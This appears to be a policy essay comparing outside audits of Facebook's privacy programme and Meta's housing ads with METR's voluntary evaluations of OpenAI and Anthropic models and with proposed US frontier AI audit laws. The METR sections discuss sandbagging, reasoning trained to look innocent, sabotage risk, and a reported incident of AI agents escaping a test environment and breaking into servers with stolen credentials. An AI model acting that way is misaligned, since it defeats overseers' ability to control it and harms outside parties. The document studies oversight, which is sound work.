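Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. For the first report, the assessor spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings, according to a cover letter from Facebook (2013). In a later letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that nine "assertions" defined its privacy programme and that 61 controls, such as training for new staff, supported them.

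PwC tested whether those controls worked, but management had written the description of the programme that PwC tested. PwC's 2017 opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). According to EPIC, an American privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain the reports, PwC gathered its evidence by interviewing employees and observing their work, in person or online. Financial auditors would consider the interviews alone weak evidence.

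In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had bought data about up to 87 million Facebook users. The seller, Cambridge University researcher Aleksandr Kogan, had collected it through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their friends, most of whom had never agreed to share anything with it.

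The app collected the data during one period that PwC assessed, and Facebook discovered the transfer during the next. PwC concluded both times that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Both reports noted that Facebook required developers to accept its terms before they could use non-public data. Kogan broke those terms by selling the data, so PwC could find that the control worked even though it had not protected users. To find the problem, PwC would have had to ask how Facebook checked what developers did with the data and which breaches it already knew about.

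EPIC had campaigned against Facebook's privacy practices for years, so it is not a neutral reader of these reports. Its argument that proper assessments would have alerted the FTC is hard to prove, because PwC might have asked the right questions and received false answers. But the assessment clause did not require Facebook to tell PwC about the transfer.

PwC's reports left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently. In 2015 the FTC asked how far the assessment covered Facebook's acquisitions. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it. PwC said that the order covered only Facebook's own programme, but that it had tested the controls the acquired companies shared with Facebook. It also offered to speak to the FTC directly. The FTC raised the same issue about the 2017 report. According to EPIC, the FTC accepted the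 written assurances both times without further inquiry.

The Justice Department alleged in 2019 that Facebook had let some developers continue collecting data about users' friends, in some cases until June 2018. If so, the practice continued throughout the period that PwC's last two reports covered. A statement printed with the FTC's *Stryker and Wright Medical; Analysis of Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2020) cites PwC's work for Facebook as a warning about monitors who may want more business from the companies they monitor. The statement's writer could not identify any recent case in which a monitor had found a material breach of an order.

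### A stronger mandate in 2019

The government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order by misleading users about their privacy and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to pay $5 billion under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into effect, with two commissioners dissenting.

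| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Facebook chooses, FTC approves | Facebook chooses; an independent board committee and the FTC approve, and the Justice Department has the same right as the FTC |
| Removing the assessor | No rule | Facebook needs a majority of the board committee |
| Facebook's duty to the assessor | None in the assessment clause | Disclose all material facts, misrepresent none, and provide all relevant material that is not privileged |
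| Management's word | No limit on relying on it | No finding may rely primarily on it |
| The assessor's task | Certify that the controls work | Judge whether the programme works, identify gaps, list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
| Who receives the reports | The FTC gets the first, and later ones on request | The FTC and the Justice Department get every report |

The duty to disclose all material facts would have mattered most in the Cambridge Analytica case. If Facebook knows that a developer has sold users' data, and this bears on whether its programme works, it must tell the assessor even if the assessor doesn't ask. British directors have a similar duty towards their company's auditor. The ban on misrepresentation covers false impressions created "by implication" as well as direct lies, so a manager could break it with a half-truth. The ban applies to officers, employees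 and lawyers who have received notice of the order. The EU's rules for platform audits require answers but do not explicitly ban misrepresentation.

Facebook can still withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. But if the FTC asks for the documents behind a report, the assessor must produce them within ten days, and cannot refuse because they are confidential or privileged or contain trade secrets. This lets the FTC check whether the evidence supports the assessor's conclusion.

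The binding text bars an assessor from relying "primarily" on management's statements, so an assessor may give them some weight if other evidence carries more. In a fact sheet about the settlement, the FTC wrote that the assessor must not rely "solely" on them. That would be a weaker rule, because an assessor could satisfy it by adding one document to a manager's assurance.

Facebook must also keep the assessor informed between reports. It sends the assessor a quarterly summary of its privacy reviews and a list of its privacy decisions. At least once a quarter, the assessor meets the board committee without managers in the room. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has probably misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must certify every quarter that the programme complies in all material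 respects and that the company has corrected or disclosed every serious failure it knows of.

### What the new assessor found

The first assessment under these terms covered six months. Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, Protti, announced in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the company had submitted the assessor's report to the FTC, the Justice Department and the board committee. Protti wrote that the agreement had already improved almost every part of the company's approach to privacy.

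The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more reserved. It concluded that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that their "maturity and completeness vary", according to the regulatory news service MLex. Protiviti also found gaps and weaknesses, including that Facebook still had to develop independent privacy standards and oversight. Facebook and the FTC blacked out the specific weaknesses before releasing the report.

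MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* questions whether the new programme and its better paperwork had made Facebook any more private, which readers cannot tell from the public version of the assessment. Protiviti's report was at least more critical than PwC's favourable opinions, as one would expect when the assessor must look for weaknesses. But the new clauses may not be the only reason, since Protiviti was also a different firm examining a new programme.

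In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had identified. Its proposals included a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta challenged the FTC's authority to change the settlement, and in January 2024 a judge refused to halt the process while Meta appealed, as Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* reports. The agency was still dealing with the question of its authority more than a year after the proposal. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a November 2024 decision on whether it could modify the order.

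### Measuring who sees a housing advertisement

In June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that the algorithms that decide which Facebook users see housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under that law at the time, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. Meta also stopped using a tool that let housing advertisers find people similar to an existing audience, and agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System*.

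A landlord might advertise a flat to adults in Chicago. The *eligible audience* is all adults in Chicago who have recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The *actual audience* is the people who see the landlord's advertisement. The Variance Reduction System is supposed to make the actual audience more like the eligible one.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's results, sets out the calculation. For each advertisement, it compares how the eligible and actual audiences divide into groups, counting each showing of an advertisement as an *impression*:

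variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

Suppose men account for 60% of the eligible impressions and women for 40%, but the actual split is 52% to 48%. The difference is 8 percentage points for each sex. The variance is half the sum of these differences, or 8%, which is within the settlement's 10% threshold but not its 5% threshold.

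Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates their race and ethnicity statistically from surnames and postal codes, and adds random noise to protect privacy. *Coverage* is the percentage of housing advertisements with a variance no higher than the threshold. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on coverage targets that rose during 2023 and then stayed at the December level for the rest of the settlement. The table shows the targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and Meta's results for September to December 2023.

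| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met all four December targets, as well as four slightly stricter ones for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. It met the 10% target for race by only 1.2 percentage points. About 41% of the advertisements still had a racial variance above 5%, and about 19% had one above 10%. The settlement permitted this remaining variance.

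### What Meta supplied and what Guidehouse could check

Meta had to produce a compliance report every four months. It also had to report how many advertisements it had wrongly classified as housing and how many housing advertisements it had missed, since the targets cannot cover the ones it misses. If Meta wanted to add new targeting options for housing advertisers, the Justice Department had 30 days to object.

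Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage figures and got exactly the same results, as expected, since it applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had prepared for each advertisement. It could catch an arithmetic error this way, but it could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly, because it did not have data on individual users.

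To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented 1,000 housing advertisements and a million users, each with a surname, postal code and sex. Meta ran these data through its sampling process and returned 30 samples of users for each advertisement. Guidehouse compared them with 30 random samples of its own and found no sign that Meta's process favoured any group. It also checked Meta's method for estimating race against its own version.

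While examining the results, Meta found that its live system had sometimes returned fewer users than requested. About 73% of the samples from late November to the end of December 2023 contained the full number. Meta had no sampling data for the rest of the four-month period, so Guidehouse had to extrapolate. It estimated that undersized samples could have raised coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The narrowest margin by which Meta had met those targets was 1.3 points, so the fault did not change the verdict.

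Testing with invented users makes it harder for a company to conceal a biased method, because the reviewer knows what the answers should look like. But it cannot show that Meta feeds complete and accurate records into the same process every day. PwC had no comparable test for what developers did with users' data.

### The court and the end of the term

A federal court entered the settlement as a final judgment and adopted the targets as an order in January 2023. Marketing Dive reported that the court would have the final say if Meta and the Justice Department disagreed over compliance. A missed target could therefore go before a judge, whereas New York City's audit law sets no targets.

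The Justice Department announced that court oversight and regular reviews would last until 27 June 2026. By January 2025 it had listed five Guidehouse reports on its case page, including one that Guidehouse updated in December 2024. Meta's duties under the settlement to meet the targets and submit to the reviews end when the oversight term expires. The Fair Housing Act continues to apply, but it does not require Meta to publish these figures, so the public could lose the measurements that would show whether the differences between audiences had grown again.

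### Ofcom's skilled person

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can impose an outside reviewer without a settlement. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets it appoint a *skilled person* to report on an online service, or require the company to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in either case. Ofcom can use this power to examine a possible breach of the Act or to understand the risk of one.

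The company, its current and former staff, and contractors whose services relate to the subject must give the skilled person all the assistance they reasonably require to prepare the report. Former staff have a similar duty when a British company auditor questions them. But the Act's main offence for giving false information concerns replies to Ofcom's own formal demands. The FTC's order is more explicit about what a company must not do when it speaks to its assessor.

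### Why narrow promises are easier to audit

Facebook promised the FTC a privacy programme that would protect users' information. The promise set no numerical target, and Facebook's own description of the programme largely determined what PwC tested. Meta later promised the Justice Department that at least 80.1% of certain advertisements would have a racial variance of no more than 10%. A result of 81.3% clearly meets that target. Guidehouse could repeat the calculation, so it had less need than PwC to rely on managers' opinions.

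The disadvantage is that the auditor checks only what the promise covers. The Justice Department also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. They also don't measure whether anyone who saw an advertisement got the home. Someone has to identify a problem before setting a target for it, and in this case the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had already investigated Meta's advertising. A narrow target for staff training set in 2012 would have been easy to audit but would not have exposed Kogan's sale of the data.

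As part of a broader commitment, the 2019 order requires Facebook to report each confirmed misuse of 500 or more users' data within 30 days. An assessor can easily check whether Facebook did so. But the 30 days begin only when Facebook confirms the misuse, so it could meet every deadline while investigating very little. The assessor still needs the broader mandate to ask how Facebook looks for misuse, which suspected cases it left unresolved, and why.

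## Questions that AI companies answer to METR voluntarily

The companies that train the most capable AI models have answered questions from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, largely because they chose to. Companies have shown METR unpublished reports and let it interview their staff, although it has no legal right to an answer. By contrast, an FTC order has required Facebook since 2020 to tell its privacy assessor the truth.

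### What METR does and who pays for it

METR studies the most advanced AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models since 2023, and has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A company therefore cannot threaten to withhold a fee from METR, but it can refuse access to its next model. METR can test some models without the developer's help, as it did with several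 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only after release and without anyone at the company to question.

Friendship could also make METR lenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

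### Why METR questioned OpenAI about GPT-5

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to judge whether it or models soon to follow posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than usual. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said this access helped make the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

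A model may fail a long programming task because the task is too hard for it, because the company trained it to do badly at such tasks, or because the company gave METR a weaker version than its own staff use. METR cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right. It therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model that METR wanted the company to confirm.

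The public report on GPT-5 omits the checklist's detailed wording. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints a similar list that METR sent to Anthropic. For each assumption, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain its answer. The main ones were:

| What the company had to confirm | What could go wrong if it was false |
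|---|---|
| It had not trained or changed the model to silently reduce abilities relevant to its safety thresholds | A low score might hide an ability that the company could restore |
| METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best the company had seen | The company's staff might get far better work from the model than METR could |
| The model had no surprising features METR did not know about, such as a notepad shared by many copies | METR would be judging a weaker system than the real one |
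| METR could read the model's raw written reasoning, and nobody had trained the model to make it look innocent | Harmless-looking reasoning would prove little |
| Nobody had seen the model try to do badly in tests | The scores might be too low because the model was holding back |
| The company had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential | METR might never ask about a problem it did not know existed |

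The last assumption resembles the statement British directors make about information their auditor needs. A director who knowingly signs a false statement can go to prison, but METR had to rely on the company's honesty and its wish to keep METR's trust.

### Which answers METR could check

OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also gathered its own evidence by using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But the strength of that evidence depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning, which depends partly on how OpenAI trained the model. METR had not observed the training, so it had to rely on what OpenAI said about it.

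Readers of the public report had to take even more on trust. Lucas Sato of METR said it left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. METR was more open in its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which included a table of METR's key assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's assertions.

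When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text METR published. A legal team may have good reason to check the text for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team, whose job is to protect the company's image, should approve an outsider's findings.

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees knew. It asked Anthropic to make the checklist available to its staff, who might notice a mistake. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

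METR had managed to interview only one employee when it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the company's. The method is sound, because an employee who has not seen the company's answer cannot simply repeat it. But one interview is very weak evidence about a whole company, and the employees who volunteer may be those with the least to complain about.

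Follow-up questions had more effect. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, for example by penalising the model for writing about bad intentions. Such pressure can teach a model to hide the intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first answered that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

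Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone lied. Anthropic appears to have given a wrong answer because it had not looked carefully enough, and a penalty for deliberate lying would not have corrected that. METR got closer to the truth because it knew enough about training to doubt the first answer, and because Anthropic was willing to look again. Anthropic also supplied estimates, which METR could not directly verify, of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the new model than into an earlier one.

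### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of *sabotage*. Anthropic used the term to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but objected to some of the reasoning. An earlier version of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. After Anthropic changed its report and answered some of the objections, the published review listed 12, three of them significant.

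METR reviewed the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. It received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report again, and METR dropped two significant objections and several minor ones.

METR withdrew some objections after Anthropic answered them privately. For instance, METR had complained that Anthropic did not analyse why the new model refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, but dropped the complaint once Anthropic explained the cause. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks each objection resolved this way, but the public cannot see the explanations that resolved them.

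METR also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for hiding those five passages. It thought that publishing any of them in full would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, but that Anthropic could safely release some information from one of them. Outsiders who can't see the passages can't make this judgement themselves. When Facebook and the FTC released Protiviti's privacy assessment without the specific weaknesses it described, readers had no comparable opinion.

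METR had weaker protection against pressure over its conclusions. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, a power METR said it wanted to remove in future. Anthropic did not use the veto and required only one change, to the wording of a minor issue. The veto still existed in October 2026, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a later report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, and they did not change any conclusions during the company's checks.

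The record of vetoes and redactions offers some reassurance. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and the record would not show that.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that evaluators could study the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

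METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in a summary published on 1 September, relying mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. METR also carried out a separate, much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it held about fifteen staff interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, also examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

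METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important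 evidence it could and could not discuss.

This resembles the rule that British company auditors must report missing explanations, except that here the auditor has seen evidence that the reader has not. Readers can see from the disclosure how much they are taking on trust. They would learn more from it if someone else with no stake in the result, such as a regulator, could read the full version. The FTC can already demand the evidence behind reports by Facebook's privacy assessor.

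The public still learned something new from METR's access to unredacted material. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the unpublished version. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

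In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is better evidence of METR's independence than a promise of independence would be.

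### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who interviews a company's staff depends on people the company can dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

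OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give a more specific reason.

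The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

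The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They warned that communications about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. An employee authorised to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something he should have kept secret. Companies also have reason to worry about whether their secrets are safe with evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing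 sensitive.

But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who gets a call from METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, and that one of them says his contact with METR was the reason. She is safest saying little if the company's rules leave any doubt about what she may say.

### What employees would need

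A company can put pressure on its staff without threatening anyone. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher. Three employees at first said that the model could likely be made into such a replacement within three months, and two said that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could be done within three months.

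The five people who gave the unwelcome answer may have misunderstood the question the first time. But METR pointed out that Anthropic had gone back to them, which might have pressured them to change their answer. If METR had run the survey itself and kept the names private, the five could have explained their answers without their employer listening.

Private interviews are the first protection employees need. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and should not tell the company who said what. Even so, managers of a small team may recognise who made a remark from its content, so the evaluator may have to combine several people's accounts or look for a document that supports the same point.

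Employees also need to know in advance what they may disclose. The company could release them in writing from their confidentiality duties when they answer the evaluator, and list the few things they must still withhold, such as passwords or files that contain a model. If it later accused someone of saying too much, both sides could consult the list. An outsider could then test whether the company has what OpenAI calls "clear policies".

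Neither measure stops a company from dismissing someone on another pretext. Facebook can remove its privacy assessor only if a majority of an independent board committee agrees, and an AI company could apply the same rule to dismissing employees who have recently dealt with an evaluator. The committee would have to see the evidence and let the evaluator comment before the dismissal took effect. A statute that forbids retaliation would be stronger, because an employee could enforce it in court.

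A legal duty to answer can help an employee who is nervous about talking to an auditor. British company law requires a clerk to answer the auditor's questions, so her managers can hardly call her answers disloyal. An engineer who gives METR the same information does so voluntarily, and the company can hold that against him.

### Four levels of assurance

Companies and evaluators have mostly agreed the terms of these visits case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and mainly describe a particular system, while at the higher levels they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

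| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of its risks | The near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
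| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The checklist for GPT-5 belongs near the bottom of this scale because METR relied so heavily on OpenAI's own statements. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had several features of the second level, including internal data and many more interviews. None of METR's work comes close to the fourth level. A company that coached its staff and prepared false records could probably still have deceived METR.

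The proposal would give auditors access, including staff interviews, in proportion to the level they are aiming for. The adjustable scope would leave room for follow-up questions like the one that led to a correction of Anthropic's answer about training. Auditors could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, with only part of the team present and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public gets a summary.

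If a company disputes a finding, the proposal would give it a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions unduly. The two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's private explanations led METR to drop some objections, and a reader cannot tell whether METR dropped each one because of a factual correction or because it was persuaded. Auditors could make this easier to judge by keeping both versions and recording what changed and why. METR did this in March 2026, when it published a list of the objections it had removed. Disputes about redactions also need a referee, since the company that wants to hide a passage should not make the final decision on whether the public needs it.

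Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from it. This is a reason for someone else to decide which level an audit has reached, though it does not make the scale wrong. The authors want a supervisory body that could take away an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

### Voluntary access and the power to refuse

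Speed is one clear advantage of the voluntary method. METR tested GPT-5 before its release, and published its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report about a month after receiving the first draft. The public may have to wait until early 2028 for the first EU audit of ChatGPT, and an AI company could release several new models in that time.

METR also brings expertise that a general audit firm may lack. PwC checked Facebook's privacy controls against the company's own description of them and missed what a developer had done with users' data. METR asked Anthropic about an obscure feature of training that could have made its evidence misleading. Trust probably helped too. Anthropic searched its own records for a mistake and reported what it found. Its lawyers might have discouraged this if the answer could have led to a fine.

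A company can decline to be questioned, and the public may never learn that METR asked. Companies with good practices have more reason to take part, so METR's published reviews may make the industry look better than it is, much as New York's published hiring audits may overrepresent good results. A company that takes part can still decide which questions to answer and, under many of the agreements so far, what METR may publish.

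Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The objection is fair, since a bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a risk report, and METR has publicly disagreed with the company in its reviews. However, METR cannot force an unwilling company to answer or penalize a dishonest one for lying.

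Lawmakers could give evaluators the power METR lacks by requiring every frontier developer to admit a qualified evaluator and answer truthfully. The law could still let specialists such as METR's choose the questions and revise them as models change. OpenAI would then be legally liable for its answers to a checklist, and an engineer who helped the evaluator would be doing what the law required.

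## Audit duties for frontier AI developers in the United States

METR could question OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies agreed to it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would have required the largest AI developers to give licensed auditors access to their records and staff. They introduced a revised version as a bill in July. Under either version, a developer could face heavy fines for denying its auditor access, but might face none for giving access and then lying to the auditor.

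Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The federal proposals also select developers by computing power and money, so Newsom's objection applies to them too.

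### The June draft

Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defined a large frontier developer as a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

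The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped someone make a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control.

Every six months, the developer would have had to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private auditor with a federal licence. The auditor would have checked whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough, a judgement PwC never had to make about Facebook's privacy programme.

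The developer had to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. It could impose security rules and "access limitations" to protect trade secrets, if it kept them narrow. The auditor had to describe any material limit in its report. The lead auditor had to sign the report and certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material.

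The auditor's duties continued between reports. If it learned something that invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety, it had to tell the government within seven days. It could refer violations to the US Attorney General, and had to do so within seven days if a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The draft required each auditor to submit a plan of its methods when it applied for a licence, but did not list questions for the auditor to ask. An auditor would lose its licence if it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work. This comes close to a duty to ask, because an auditor that promised to interview the people who run a model's training and never did so would risk losing its licence.

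### What changed in July

The sponsors and four colleagues introduced the new bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) keeps much of section 112 but splits the work between two kinds of audit.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
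|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI ("large"), or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |
| Audit of compliance | Half-yearly, by a licensed auditor | Yearly, by an outsider who needs no licence |
| Assessment of whether the framework is good enough | Part of the same audit | Very large developers only, by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |
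| Limits the developer may impose on a licensed auditor | Security rules, confidentiality and access limitations | Security rules and confidentiality |
| Publication of each report | Not required | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
| Auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Tells the Attorney General within 7 days | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Government power to suspend a model | None specified | Emergency orders |
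| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws | Blocks laws on AI model development | Blocks new duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The yearly audit is the weaker of the two. The auditor checks only whether the developer "substantially complied" with a framework the developer wrote, although federal regulations would set the framework's minimum contents. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must explain its methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but the bill does not expressly require it to disclose what the auditor could not see. A developer that has spent $9 billion on AI over three years would face only the yearly audit.

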